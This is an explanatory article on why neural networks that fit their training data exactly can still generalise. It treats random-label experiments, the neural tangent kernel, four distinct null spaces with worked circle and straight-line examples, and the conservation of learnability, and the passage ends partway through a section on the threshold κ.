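# Why neural networks that fit their training data exactly can still generalise, and the role of the training kernel's null space

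## Exact fitting, test error and the kernel description of a network

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training tunes until the function reproduces a set of examples. Large networks often reproduce their examples exactly, including wrong labels and random noise, and still predict new data well. Statisticians long regarded a perfect fit to noisy data as a sign that a model would predict new data poorly, and researchers still dispute why it so often does little harm in neural networks. One family of explanations replaces the trained network with kernel regression, an older method whose expected error on new data mathematicians can calculate. This description splits the function behind the data into components that the method can recover from examples and components that lie in a null space, the set of inputs that a linear operation sends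 to zero, and cannot be recovered.

In supervised learning, the training data are n pairs (x₁, y₁), …, (xₙ, yₙ) of an input and a label, such as a photograph and the name of the object in it. The training error is the average mistake on these pairs. The test error, which is the one that matters in use, is the average mistake on new pairs from the same source. A mistake can be a wrong class or the squared difference between the prediction and the label. A model generalises if its test error is low, though some authors use the word for a small gap between the two errors. A model interpolates if it fits the training data exactly, so that its training error is zero. It is overparameterised if it has more adjustable parameters than training examples.

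Classical theory does not guarantee that an overparameterised model will generalise. It bounds the gap between test and training error by a measure of the complexity of the functions available to the model, divided by the number of examples. Petersen and Zech (2025) explain in *Mathematical theory of deep learning* that this complexity is roughly the number of parameters for networks of a fixed design. The bound is therefore uninformative once parameters outnumber examples. A textbook example of the danger is a polynomial that has enough coefficients to pass through every noisy data point but swings wildly between them.

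### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues made the problem hard to ignore in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They trained each of several standard image-classification networks twice, once on the true labels and once on random labels. The networks fitted even the random labels, which had no relation to the images, with the same training settings and only a modest increase in training time.

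One of the networks was a small version of Inception with 1,649,402 parameters. Its training set was CIFAR10, which has 50,000 small pictures in ten classes, so random guessing gives 10% accuracy. On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training pictures in 1,000 classes, guessing gives 0.1%. The figures below come from Zhang and colleagues, for runs without explicit regularisation, which is anything added to keep a model from fitting its data too closely.

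| Network and data | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units, CIFAR10 | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three layers of 512 units, CIFAR10 | random | 100% | 10.48% |
| Inception V3, ImageNet | true | 99.53% | 59.80% |
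| Inception V3, ImageNet | random | 95.20% | 0.11% |

Regularisation explains only a small part of the good test results. The small Inception network reached 89.05% accuracy on the test images with data augmentation (training on randomly cropped copies) and weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), and 85.75% without either. When the experimenters corrupted only a fraction of the labels, the networks still fitted all the training data, and the test error rose steadily with that fraction until it reached 90%, the error rate of guessing. So a network can learn from the signal that remains in the labels while also memorising the noise.

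These results undercut a whole class of theoretical guarantees. Take the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions H can match random signs σᵢ = ±1 on the training inputs:

R = E_σ [ max over h in H of (1/n) Σᵢ σᵢ h(xᵢ) ].

For functions with values between −1 and 1, R equals 1 if H can match every pattern of signs. The usual theorem bounds the test error by the training error plus a multiple of R. When R is near 1, this bound is 100% or higher, so it gives no information about the test error. Bounds based on the VC dimension, the largest number of points to which a set of functions can assign every possible labelling, have the same problem.

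The two small Inception runs share their architecture, training procedure and images, yet one has a test error of about 14% and the other about 90%. A bound on test error that depends only on what the runs share must hold for both, so it cannot fall below about 90%. The same limit applies to bounds based on uniform stability, which measures how much a training procedure reacts to the replacement of one example, because its definition takes the worst case over all labellings. The limit does not apply to bounds that depend on the labels or on the particular solution that training found.

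### Kernel machines behave the same way

Belkin, Ma and Mandal (2018), in *To Understand Deep Learning We Need to Understand Kernel Learning*, gave a reason to doubt that depth explains why networks that fit their training data exactly can still generalise. A kernel is a function k(x, x′) that measures the similarity of two inputs, and a kernel machine predicts with a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and each training input. Two common choices are the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖²/2σ²), and the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖/σ), where σ sets the distance over which similarity fades. Training sets only the weights in the sum, so the problem is linear.

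Belkin and colleagues trained such machines to an exact or nearly exact fit on six real datasets. On MNIST, a collection of 60,000 handwritten digits, the interpolating Gaussian machine had a test error of 1.24% and the Laplacian one 1.57%. Stopping the Gaussian machine's training before it reached an exact fit lowered its error only to 1.21%.

In the trials with added noise, the harm from fitting the noise exactly ranged from slight to large, depending on the method. The trials used 15,000 of the digits and gave a tenth of them a random label. Even a perfect classifier errs 9% of the time against labels corrupted this way, since a random label is right one time in ten. The interpolating Laplacian machine erred 11.41% of the time and the Gaussian machine 12.16%, compared with 2.39% and 2.07% when trained on clean labels. If training on noise had done no harm, their error rates would have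 been about 11.2% and 10.9%, so fitting the noise added roughly 0.3 and 1.3 percentage points. The nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the closest training example and therefore also interpolates, went from 4.60% to 21.21%, and about eight points of that rise were avoidable.

The difficulty of fitting noise does not predict the test error either. On MNIST, the Laplacian kernel machine took 4 passes through the data to fit the true labels and 7 to fit random ones, while the Gaussian machine took 20 and 873. The two machines still had similar test errors.

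Standard kernel theory failed here too, because its bounds grow with the norm of the fitted function, a measure of size that penalises rapid variation. Belkin and colleagues proved that, when labels are noisy, any function from a Gaussian kernel that fits n points in d dimensions with a fixed margin on a fixed share of them must have a norm above A·exp(B·n^(1/d)) for some positive constants A and B. Bounds that grow as a power of the norm therefore diverge as data accumulate, while the measured test error stays low. Belkin and colleagues advised theorists to understand kernel machines first, since these have an explicit solution to analyse, which deep networks generally lack. Many theorists did so.

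Researchers still disagree about how well this generalisation is understood. The central problem in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) is why a learning algorithm generalises well without a simple class of models, and *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the absence of overfitting as "poorly understood". *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) argues instead that even a simple polynomial model can reproduce the behaviour, and that long-standing frameworks such as PAC-Bayes bounds give non-trivial guarantees for real networks. These frameworks take into account the solution found as well as the set of possible solutions. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that generalisation theory must be rebuilt from scratch, but a guarantee for a given solution does not fully explain which functions a network will learn and which it will miss.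 That level of detail is best established for linear models. *Benign Overfitting and the Geometry of the Ridge Regression Solution* (2025) calls minimum-norm linear regression the most complete case, and *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) adds that related analyses extend to certain kernel methods.

### From a network to a kernel

Kernels would be only an analogy for networks if there were no way to turn one into the other. There is one, and it starts with a straight-line approximation. Write f(x; θ) for the output of a network with parameters θ, and θ₀ for the parameters at the start of training. If training moves the parameters only a little, then

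f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀)·(θ − θ₀),

where ∇f is the list of derivatives of the output with respect to each parameter. The right-hand side is still a complicated function of the input x, but it is linear in θ. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, showed that the inner product of these gradients governs training:

k(x, x′) = ∇f(x; θ₀)·∇f(x′; θ₀).

The kernel k is called the neural tangent kernel, or more plainly the training kernel. If a small training step corrects the output at x′, k(x, x′) gives how much the step also changes the output at x.

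The Gram matrix K is the n-by-n matrix of kernel values between training inputs, Kᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ). It has no negative eigenvalues, because for any numbers cᵢ the sum Σ cᵢcⱼKᵢⱼ is the squared length of the vector Σ cᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀).

Now train the linearised model by gradient descent on the squared error, and suppose for simplicity that its output starts at zero for every input. Each step changes θ by some combination of the n vectors ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀), so at any time θ − θ₀ = Σ αᵢ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀) for some weights αᵢ. Putting this back into the linear formula gives the prediction Σ αᵢk(x, xᵢ), which is a kernel machine. On the training inputs its predictions are the vector Kα. An exact fit requires Kα = y, and if K is invertible the only solution is α = K⁻¹y. With k(x) for the vector of similarities between x and the n training inputs, the trained model is

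f̂(x) = k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y.

When K is invertible, training eventually fits the labels exactly. In continuous time, with learning rate η, the outputs on the training inputs after time t are (I − e^(−ηKt))y. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) gives this formula and the matching one for new inputs. The error along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s shrinks as e^(−ηst), so training fits patterns in the labels faster when their eigenvalues are larger.

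An overparameterised linear model has infinitely many exact fits, and gradient descent from zero output finds the one closest to its starting point. If gradient descent ends at θ, any other exact fit is θ + v, where v is a nonzero vector with ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀)·v = 0 for every training input xᵢ. Such a v is perpendicular to θ − θ₀, so by Pythagoras adding it increases the distance from θ₀. The function that gradient descent finds is therefore the minimum-norm interpolant. If the initial output f₀ is not zero, the final prediction includes an extra term, f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X), where f₀(X) lists the initial outputs on the training inputs. This term vanishes at the training inputs but not elsewhere. In very wide networks it averages to zero over random starts, as Jacot and colleagues showed, but it remains in the predictions of any single network.

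The traditional remedy for overfitting is a ridge, a penalty δ‖f‖² on the norm of the fitted function, which gives up exact fit for smoothness. With the ridge, the prediction at x is k(x)ᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹y. As δ shrinks to zero, the fitted function approaches the minimum-norm interpolant, so fitting that interpolant is also called ridgeless kernel regression. A ridge is sometimes unnecessary. In *Just Interpolate*, Liang and Rakhlin (2020) trained kernel regressions to tell pairs of MNIST digits apart, using nine ridge settings from 0 to 1.28, and zero performed best for virtually every pair. A ridge did help in a kernel experiment by Zhang and colleagues on CIFAR10 images preprocessed by a random convolutional network, where it cut the test error from 17% to 15%.

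A smaller norm does not always mean better prediction either. On MNIST, Zhang and colleagues found that better preprocessing halved the test error of the minimum-norm fit, from 1.2% to 0.6%, while its norm rose from about 220 to 390. The norm can be used to rank exact fits only when they share the same kernel.

### Eigenmodes, with an example on a circle

The formula k(x)ᵀK⁻¹y depends on the particular sample. To find out what a kernel can learn in principle, theorists replace the Gram matrix by the kernel operator T, which averages a function g against the kernel over the whole input distribution:

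(Tg)(x) = E_x′[k(x, x′) g(x′)].

An eigenmode of the operator T is a function φ that T only rescales, so Tφ = λφ. The factor λ is the mode's eigenvalue, and it is never negative.

For an example, let the inputs be points on a circle, each given by an angle t, with all angles equally likely. Take the kernel

k(t, t′) = 1 + cos(t − t′) + ¼ cos 2(t − t′).

Averaging cos t′ against this kernel gives ½ cos t, so cos t is an eigenmode with eigenvalue ½, and so is sin t. The constant function has eigenvalue 1, and cos 2t and sin 2t have eigenvalue ⅛. The average is exactly zero for cos 3t and all higher-frequency waves. On a circle, any kernel that depends only on the difference of angles has waves like these as its eigenmodes, and the choice of kernel determines only their eigenvalues.

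The functions a kernel can express form its reproducing kernel Hilbert space, or RKHS. In the example, these are the combinations of the five waves with positive eigenvalues. The minimum-norm interpolant minimises the norm of this space. If f = Σ cᵢφᵢ, with each φᵢ scaled to a mean square of 1, then ‖f‖² = Σ cᵢ²/λᵢ, so a component of a given size adds more to the norm when its eigenvalue is smaller. In the example, cos t has squared norm 1 and cos 2t, which has the same amplitude, has squared norm 4.

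Two training points, t = 0 with label 1 and t = π with label −1, illustrate the formula. The Gram matrix has 2.25 on the diagonal and 0.25 off it, so the weights K⁻¹y are ½ and −½, and the prediction ½k(t, 0) − ½k(t, π) simplifies to cos t. The function cos t + sin t also fits both points, but it is not the minimum-norm solution because its squared norm is 2, compared with 1 for cos t.

If the true function is cos t, the two examples are enough to recover it everywhere. If it is cos t + sin t, the prediction misses sin t, which is zero at both training inputs. Sin t belongs to a null space due to the sample, so a third example at another angle would reveal it. If the true function is cos 3t, the two labels are again 1 and −1, so the prediction is again cos t. More examples would change the prediction, but this kernel cannot express cos 3t with any number of examples, because cos 3t belongs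 to a null space due to the kernel itself.

### When the description is exact

All of this concerns the linearised network. In a real network, the gradients change as the parameters move, so the kernel changes too. In the limit of very wide layers, called the fixed-kernel regime, this change disappears and training is equivalent to kernel regression.

Jacot and colleagues proved that, in the limit of infinitely wide hidden layers, the kernel at the start of training does not depend on the random initial parameters and stays constant during training. Their theorem covers fully connected networks with independent Gaussian initial parameters and a factor of 1/√width in each layer. To prove that the kernel stays constant, they also assume a smooth activation function (the nonlinear step inside each unit), but they did not think smoothness was essential, and their own experiments used the ReLU,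 max(0, z), which has a corner at zero. In the proof, they take the layer widths to infinity one after another, with a fixed, finite dataset.

Lee and colleagues show how quickly the error of the linear approximation shrinks with width. They assume that every hidden layer has width m, that the Gram matrix of the limiting kernel has smallest eigenvalue λ_min > 0 and largest λ_max, and that the learning rate is below 2/(λ_min + λ_max). Then, with high probability, the output of a network trained on squared error stays within order 1/√m of its linearisation throughout training, at any given input of length at most 1. The kernel on the training inputs also changes by at most order 1/√m. Each parameter's change vanishes as m grows, but there are so many parameters that the output still changes enough to fit the labels.

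For their test errors to match, the network and the kernel method must make similar predictions across all new inputs at once. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks*, review a theorem that guarantees this for two-layer ReLU networks. With a suitable initialisation and enough width, the two predictors are arbitrarily close over all inputs and all training times, so their test errors are also arbitrarily close. In this regime, one can therefore explain why the network generalises by studying its kernel.

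Experiments at finite width partly agree with the kernel description. Jacot and colleagues tracked the kernel of a four-layer network on inputs from the unit circle. After 200 training steps, it had grown visibly at width 500 but hardly changed at width 10,000. Lee and colleagues trained a residual network with 1,024 channels per layer on all 50,000 CIFAR10 training images, and its outputs stayed close to those of its linearised copy. They also found that the discrepancy grows with the size of the dataset, so larger datasets need wider networks. Under the cross-entropy loss common in classification, they found that the two models can differ greatly late in training.

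The kernel description is exact only when the kernel is fixed before training on any labels. A network in this regime cannot adapt its measure of similarity to the task. Many trained networks do adapt it, which is known as feature learning, and Li and colleagues say that no fixed-kernel theory can account for this. *Fit without fear* (2021), a survey otherwise sympathetic to the kernel programme, said "the jury is still out" on whether kernels can give a conclusive account of generalisation in networks.

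## Four different null spaces

In the circle example, the two labels gave no information about sin t, and the kernel could not represent cos 3t however many labels there were. Both limitations are called null spaces, as are two other objects in the same calculations. Confusing the four leads to false conclusions, for example that a network able to fit any labels has no null space and can therefore learn any function.

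For a network with p parameters, let J be the n-by-p matrix whose i-th row is the gradient ∇f(xᵢ; θ₀). In the linearised network, changing the parameters by v changes the training outputs by Jv, and the Gram matrix is K = JJᵀ. T is again the kernel operator.

| Null space | What it contains | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter null space | changes v to the p parameters | Jv = 0 |
| Null space of the Gram matrix | lists c of n numbers, one per training example | Kc = 0 |
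| Sample null space | functions g in the RKHS | g(xᵢ) = 0 at every training input |
| Population null space | functions g of the input | Tg = 0 |

### A straight line through one point

Take the model f(x) = a + bx and a single training example, x = 1 with label 2. The gradient with respect to (a, b) is (1, x) for all parameter values, so the linear description is exact. The training kernel is k(x, x′) = 1 + xx′, and J is the single row (1, 1).

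The squared error is (a + b − 2)². Its derivatives with respect to a and b are equal, so gradient descent always changes a and b by the same amount, and a − b keeps its initial value. Starting from a = b = 0, training ends at a = b = 1, and the line 1 + x predicts 4 at x = 3. Starting from a = 1, b = −1, it ends at a = 2, b = 0, a constant line that also fits the example exactly but predicts 2 at x = 3.

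The parameter null space consists of the multiples of (1, −1), because raising a and lowering b by the same amount leaves the output at x = 1 unchanged. This change adds a multiple of 1 − x to the line, and these multiples form the sample null space. The two trained lines, 2 and 1 + x, differ by 1 − x. The Gram matrix is the single number 2, so its null space contains only zero, and the model can fit any label at x = 1.

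The population null space depends on the input distribution. Suppose all inputs between −3 and 3 are equally likely. The kernel operator turns g into E[g] + x·E[x′g(x′)], so g is in the null space if both averages are zero, as they are for x² − 3. Now suppose the true function is 1 + x², which also equals 2 at x = 1. It is the sum of the constant 4, which is its best straight-line approximation, and x² − 3, which is in the null space.

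More data affects the four spaces differently. For this model, with all training inputs distinct, their dimensions are:

| Training points | Parameter | Gram matrix | Sample | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | infinite |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | infinite |
| 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | infinite |

Two points determine a line. With three or more points, no line fits most lists of labels, and the Gram matrix has a null space.

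### Parameter directions that training never moves

The constant difference a − b is an example of a general rule that a step of gradient descent has no component along any direction v with Jv = 0. Let r be the vector of derivatives of the training loss with respect to the n training outputs. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the parameters is Jᵀr, so v·(Jᵀr) = (Jv)·r = 0. In the linearised network, J stays the same throughout training, so the component of the parameters in the parameter null space keeps its initial value. In a network whose J changes during training, a direction that is null at the start may not stay null.

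This argument also holds for losses other than squared error. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *A type of generalization error induced by initialization in deep neural networks*, proved that if J has rank n, gradient descent in continuous time reaches the exact fit whose parameters are closest to the starting point, under every loss in a broad class. They trained a network with two hidden layers of 500 units on four points of the curve sin 4x, once with squared errors and once with the fourth powers of the errors, and the two trained functions overlapped at the test points too. Cross-entropy is outside the class because it reaches its minimum only as the parameters go to infinity.

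The parameter null space has dimension at least p − n, or p minus the total number of training outputs if each example has several. The small Inception network had 1,649,402 parameters and ten outputs for each of 50,000 images, so at least 1,149,402 parameter dimensions were null at any point in training. Adding examples can shrink this space, and widening the network enlarges it.

A large parameter null space can be harmless. If the intercept of the line is written as a₁ + a₂, raising a₁ and lowering a₂ by the same amount changes no prediction at any x, so this null direction cannot affect test error. But the extra parameter changes the kernel to 2 + xx′, so gradient descent from zero ends at the line 4/3 + 2x/3. This line predicts 10/3 at x = 3, where the original model predicted 4.

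Other null directions do change predictions away from the training inputs, and there the initial parameters matter. Advani and Saxe (2017), in *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks*, calculated the effect for a linear model with p weights and n random Gaussian inputs. A "teacher" with random weights of variance s² produced the labels, with noise of variance σ², and the trained model started from random weights of variance s₀². When n is less than p, the noise is weak and training stops at about the best moment, the test error is approximately

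(s² + s₀²)(1 − n/p) + σ².

Training never changes the weights along a fraction 1 − n/p of the directions, which Advani and Saxe call the frozen subspace. Along these directions, the error is the difference between the teacher's weight and an unrelated initial weight, so the two variances add. With half as many examples as weights, a model that starts from zero has an error of s²/2 plus the noise. If its initial weights are as large as the teacher's, the error is s² plus the noise, which is no better than predicting zero for every input. When there are more examples than weights, the frozen subspace disappears, and the initial weights no longer matter in this approximation.

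Advani and Saxe also simulated ReLU networks in which training changed only the output weights. A teacher network with 30 hidden units supplied 300 examples, with noise as strong as the signal. When the weights started near zero and training stopped early, the best student was the largest they tried. It had 16,326 hidden units, though 300 examples can determine at most 300 combinations of its output weights. Without early stopping, the best student had about 60 units. When the labels were nearly free of noise, the largest student did best even after long training. In these trials, the weight directions that training never changed did no harm provided they started near zero, but training could still fit noise along the other directions.

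*Minnorm training* (2018) tests the cause more directly. It reports that in deep linear networks with too few examples to determine the weights, the test error from ordinary gradient descent depended on the scale of the initial weights. An algorithm for finding exact fits with small weights, which shrank the weights in the frozen subspace, removed this dependence. It eventually matched a model from which the experimenters had deleted those weights by hand.

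### What remains of the initial function

Starting training from the function f₀ instead of from zero adds f₀(x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹f₀(X) to the final prediction. This term is f₀ minus the same kernel method's fit to the values of f₀ at the training inputs. In the straight-line example, the initial function 1 − x is zero at the only training input, so that fit is zero and all of 1 − x remains in the final prediction.

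Zhang, Xu and colleagues used this formula to split the test error into two parts. In very wide networks, the extra term averages to zero over random starts, so the cross term in the squared error does too. The expected test error is therefore the error from a zero start plus the mean square of the extra term, which means a random start cannot reduce the error on average. A particular start can still give a lower error than a zero start. For example, if the true function is the constant 2, starting at 1 − x gives exactly the right line, while starting at zero does not.

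Small initial weights reduce this error, but they have a cost in deep networks. Setting every weight to zero stops learning altogether, because the gradients vanish there, and very small weights make training slow at first. They can also take the network out of the fixed-kernel regime. Zhang, Xu and colleagues proposed antisymmetric initialisation to avoid both problems. It uses two copies of the network with identical initial parameters and takes as output

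(f(x; θ) − f(x; θ′))/√2.

The initial output is zero everywhere, although the weights are not small. Each copy contributes half of the original kernel, so their sum is the original kernel. An older trick that duplicates only the last layer's units, with opposite output weights, also makes the initial output zero, but in deeper networks it removes the earlier layers' contribution to the kernel.

In experiments, the formula predicted the outputs of very wide networks well on ten points of sin 4x and on Boston house prices, with 400 houses for training and 106 for testing. Antisymmetric initialisation gave a much lower test error on the house prices. It also sped up training and improved test results on MNIST, although the theory does not apply to the network used there, which had ordinary width and was trained with cross-entropy. The benefit may not be as large in ordinary practice, because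 the initial weights in the sin 4x and house-price experiments were five or ten times a common scale, which makes the initial function unusually large.

The extra error shrinks with more examples, but sometimes slowly. Chen, Li and Lin (2024), in *On the Impacts of the Random Initialization in the Neural Tangent Kernel*, proved that learning a target f* from an initial function f₀ gives the same error as learning f* − f₀ from zero, at any stopping time. This difference is hard to learn even if f* is smooth, because a very wide network with standard random weights starts as a function that is rough relative to the training kernel. They also showed that, for noisy labels and inputs spread evenly over a d-dimensional sphere, the error falls no faster than n^(−3/(d+3)) for any stopping time that grows with n, the number of examples.

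With d = 10, halving an error that falls at this rate takes about 20 times as many examples. If the initial function is zero, the target is in the RKHS and the stopping time is well chosen, about four times as many examples are enough to halve the upper bound on the error. Widening the network does not remove the problem, because the initial function stays roughly the same size. In trials with d = 5 and d = 10, error fell faster with n for networks with antisymmetric starts than for those with standard starts.

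Chen and colleagues take the slow rate as evidence against the fixed-kernel theory, because networks with standard initialisation work well on images with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. The evidence is suggestive, but a rate alone does not determine how large the error is at a given sample size, so the part of the error that shrinks slowly could still be small in practice.

### Label patterns that the model cannot fit

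The null space of the Gram matrix K consists of directions in the space of training labels. For any list c of one number per training example, cᵀKc is the squared length of Jᵀc. So if Kc = 0, then Jᵀc = 0, and c·(Jv) = 0 for every parameter change v. No parameter change can move the training outputs along c, so any error the model has along c at the start of training remains at the end.

The simplest case is two examples at the same input. If the straight-line model receives x = 1 twice, with labels 2 and 3, every entry of the Gram matrix is 2, and (1, −1) is in its null space. Training moves both outputs to 2.5, leaving an error of 0.5 on each example. For the distinct inputs 0, 1 and 2, the list (1, −2, 1) is in the null space because it measures how far the three labels bend away from a line.

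This null space contains only zero if and only if the model can fit arbitrary labels. Adding examples can increase its dimension but never reduce it, whereas adding parameters can reduce it. The null space also depends on the architecture. Chen and colleagues gave the first layer of their network a bias term, a constant added to each unit's input, so that the limiting kernel's Gram matrix would be invertible for distinct inputs.

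A label pattern in this null space does not affect the predictions of a model that starts from zero. This protects against higher test error if the pattern is noise, but increases test error if the pattern is signal. An interpolating network lacks this protection because it fits every component of the labels, including the noise.

The term "nuisance space" can be confused with "null space". *Generalization Guarantees for Neural Networks* (Oymak, Fabian and colleagues, 2019) divides label patterns into an "information space" and a "nuisance space" by a cutoff on the singular values of J, which are the square roots of the eigenvalues of K. The nuisance space consists of the patterns below the cutoff. Gradient descent still fits these patterns, but slowly, unless their eigenvalues are exactly zero. Early stopping can therefore keep them out of the predictions, but training to an exact fit cannot.

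### Minimum-norm interpolation as a projection

The sample null space accounts for everything that the minimum-norm interpolant misses when the labels have no noise and the target is in the RKHS. The proof rests on the defining property of an RKHS: the value of a function g at x equals its inner product with the kernel function k(·, x),

g(x) = ⟨g, k(·, x)⟩.

So g is zero at every training input exactly when g is perpendicular to all n functions k(·, xᵢ). Let S be the set of all linear combinations of these n functions. Every function in the RKHS is the sum of a part in S and a perpendicular part in the sample null space.

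The minimum-norm interpolant f̂ = Σ αᵢk(·, xᵢ) is in S. Because f̂ and the target f* agree at the training inputs, f* − f̂ is in the sample null space. So f̂ is the orthogonal projection of the target onto S, and the error is exactly the target's sample-null component. By Pythagoras,

‖f*‖² = ‖f̂‖² + ‖f* − f̂‖².

For the straight line, the squared norm of a + bx is a² + b². If the target is the constant 2, the interpolant is 1 + x and the missed part is 1 − x. Each has squared norm 2, and these add up to the target's squared norm of 4. If the target is 1 + x, a single example recovers it completely. The interpolant and the missed part are perpendicular in the RKHS inner product, but generally not when the inner product is an average over the inputs, so the missed norm is not the test error.

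The same reasoning applies when the initial function f₀ is nonzero and lies in the RKHS. Training replaces the component of f₀ in S with that of the target f* and leaves the rest unchanged, so the final error is the sample-null component of f₀ − f*. If the labels contain noise, the prediction also includes the kernel's fit to the noise, and this fit is in S.

The projection also limits the error at each test point. From n noise-free labels, the largest possible error at x for a target of norm at most 1 is

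P(x) = √(k(x, x) − k(x)ᵀK⁻¹k(x)),

which is the RKHS norm of the part of k(·, x) outside S. In the example, k(3, 3) = 10, k(3, 1) = 4 and K = 2, so P(3) = √(10 − 16/2) = √2. The function (1 − x)/√2 has norm 1 and reaches this error, since the interpolant of its single label, 0, is zero everywhere. *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces* (2025) shows that P(x) is also the remaining standard deviation at x if the unknown function is a random draw from a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions, with covariance k. The bound tells an experimenter where the sample leaves predictions undetermined, without any test labels, but only for targets that the kernel can express.

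Each new example removes at most one dimension from the sample null space. In the straight-line model, two distinct inputs reduce it to the zero function. An infinitely wide network generally has an infinite-dimensional RKHS, so some sample null space remains after any finite number of examples. The target's component in it may still become very small. At finite width, adding units can add functions to the RKHS, which can enlarge the sample null space.

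### Functions that the kernel cannot express

The population null space does not depend on the training sample, so adding examples does not change it. If Tg = 0, then the average of g(x)(Tg)(x) is zero. This average equals the squared length of E[∇f(x; θ₀)g(x)], so g has zero average product with every component of the network's gradient. Therefore, no kernel machine built from these gradients can have a component along g. Guo, He and Morel (2026) call these functions unlearnable in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* and argue that the error left after training concentrates near the population null space.

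The population null space depends on the input distribution and, through the kernel, on the architecture. If inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 6 instead of from −3 to 3, the best straight-line approximation to x² is 6x − 6. The remainder, x² − 6x + 6, is now in the null space, and x² − 3 no longer is. Making a wide network wider has little effect on the space, because the kernel is already close to its infinite-width limit.

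A function in the population null space is usually nonzero at the training inputs, so it changes the labels. When the target is 1 + x², the population-null component x² − 3 equals −2 at x = 1 and changes the label there from 4 to 2. A sample-null component such as 1 − x is zero at x = 1 and does not affect the label. The test error is at least the null energy, the mean square of the population-null component, which is 7.2 in this example. The altered labels can raise the error further.

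A kernel that can fit any training labels exactly may still be unable to express part of the target function. Suppose a kernel on the circle gives a positive eigenvalue to every wave except cos 3t and sin 3t. At any finite set of distinct angles, some combination of the other waves takes the same values as cos 3t, so the kernel can fit those values. Its Gram matrix has no null space and its training error is zero, but it cannot express cos 3t on the whole circle.

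## Learnability: how much of each eigenmode a sample can teach

Because the minimum-norm interpolant is a projection of the target, it recovers some functions completely from a given sample, misses others, and recovers most of them in part. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021), in *The Eigenlearning Framework*, measure the recovered share with a number they call learnability. Take a target f with a mean square of 1 and noise-free labels, and let f̂ be the kernel method's prediction. The learnability of f on that sample is the average product of target and prediction over all inputs,

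L(f) = E[f(x) f̂(x)].

The learnability of f at sample size n is the average of this quantity over random training sets of size n. For an eigenmode φᵢ, it is the average coefficient of φᵢ in the prediction. This learnability lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0 with no data, and never falls as the sample grows.

The values below are for the circle kernel 1 + cos(t − t′) + ¼ cos 2(t − t′), with training inputs at 0 and π. The waves are unscaled, so each average product is divided by the wave's mean square.

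| Target | Labels at 0 and π | Prediction | Learnability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 cos 2t | 0.8 |
| cos t | 1, −1 | cos t | 1 |
| sin t | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cos 2t | 1, 1 | 0.8 + 0.2 cos 2t | 0.2 |
| sin 2t | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cos 3t | 1, −1 | cos t | 0 |

The labels 1 and 1 could come from the constant function or from cos 2t. The prediction is the same in both cases, so each target is only partly learned. Like cos 3t, all higher waves have learnability 0. The column adds up to 2, the number of examples.

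### The total equals the number of examples

That total is no accident. Let uᵢ be the list of values of φᵢ at the n training inputs. The kernel is k(x, x′) = Σ λᵢφᵢ(x)φᵢ(x′), so the Gram matrix is K = Σ λᵢuᵢuᵢᵀ. If φᵢ is the target, the labels are uᵢ, the weights are (K + δI)⁻¹uᵢ, and the coefficient of φᵢ in the prediction is λᵢuᵢᵀ(K + δI)⁻¹uᵢ. Adding these coefficients over all modes gives

Σ L(φᵢ) = tr[K(K + δI)⁻¹] = Σⱼ sⱼ/(sⱼ + δ),

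where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and the sⱼ are the n eigenvalues of K. At zero ridge every term on the right is 1, so the total is n. With a positive ridge the total is smaller.

This sum is also the trace of the linear map from target to prediction. A trace has the same value in every orthonormal basis, so the total is n for any complete set of orthogonal functions, not only for the eigenmodes. Simon and colleagues call this the conservation of learnability. It is exact for every individual sample, however small, provided that K is invertible. If K has a null space, the total at zero ridge is the number of positive eigenvalues of K. For the straight-line model, the total therefore stays at 2 as more examples are added.

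Simon and colleagues demonstrated the law on ten points on a circle, n of which served as training inputs. A rotation-invariant kernel on these points has ten eigenmodes. The team fitted each mode in turn as the target, using the same training inputs, and recorded its learnability. They did this with kernel regression and wide networks, varying the activation function and the number of hidden layers. The ten learnabilities added up to n exactly for the kernels and approximately for the networks. How the total was divided among the modes depended on the architecture.

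Because of the conservation law, no kernel can learn every target well. The classic "no free lunch" theorem also rules out a universally good learning method, but it averages over all possible targets, a set so large that the result rarely helps in practice. The conservation law averages only over the functions in a single basis. Two kernels with the same n examples have the same total learnability, and a kernel suits a task if most of that total goes to the modes that make up the target. Simon and colleagues also proved that raising a mode's eigenvalue can only raise that mode's learnability and can only lower the others'.

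### The threshold κ

To see how the total divides, take φᵢ as the target again, at zero ridge. An exact fit can contain some amount c of φᵢ itself, and the other modes must then reproduce (1 − c)φᵢ at the training inputs. Using φᵢ costs c²/λᵢ in squared norm. Write 1/κᵢ for the smallest squared norm with which the other modes can reproduce φᵢ at the training inputs, so that their share costs (1 − c)²/κᵢ. The total cost is lowest at

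c = λᵢ/(λᵢ + κᵢ),

and this c is the learnability of φᵢ on that sample. Simon and colleagues reach the same expression by matrix algebra. So far everything is exact, but κᵢ depends on the sample and on the mode.

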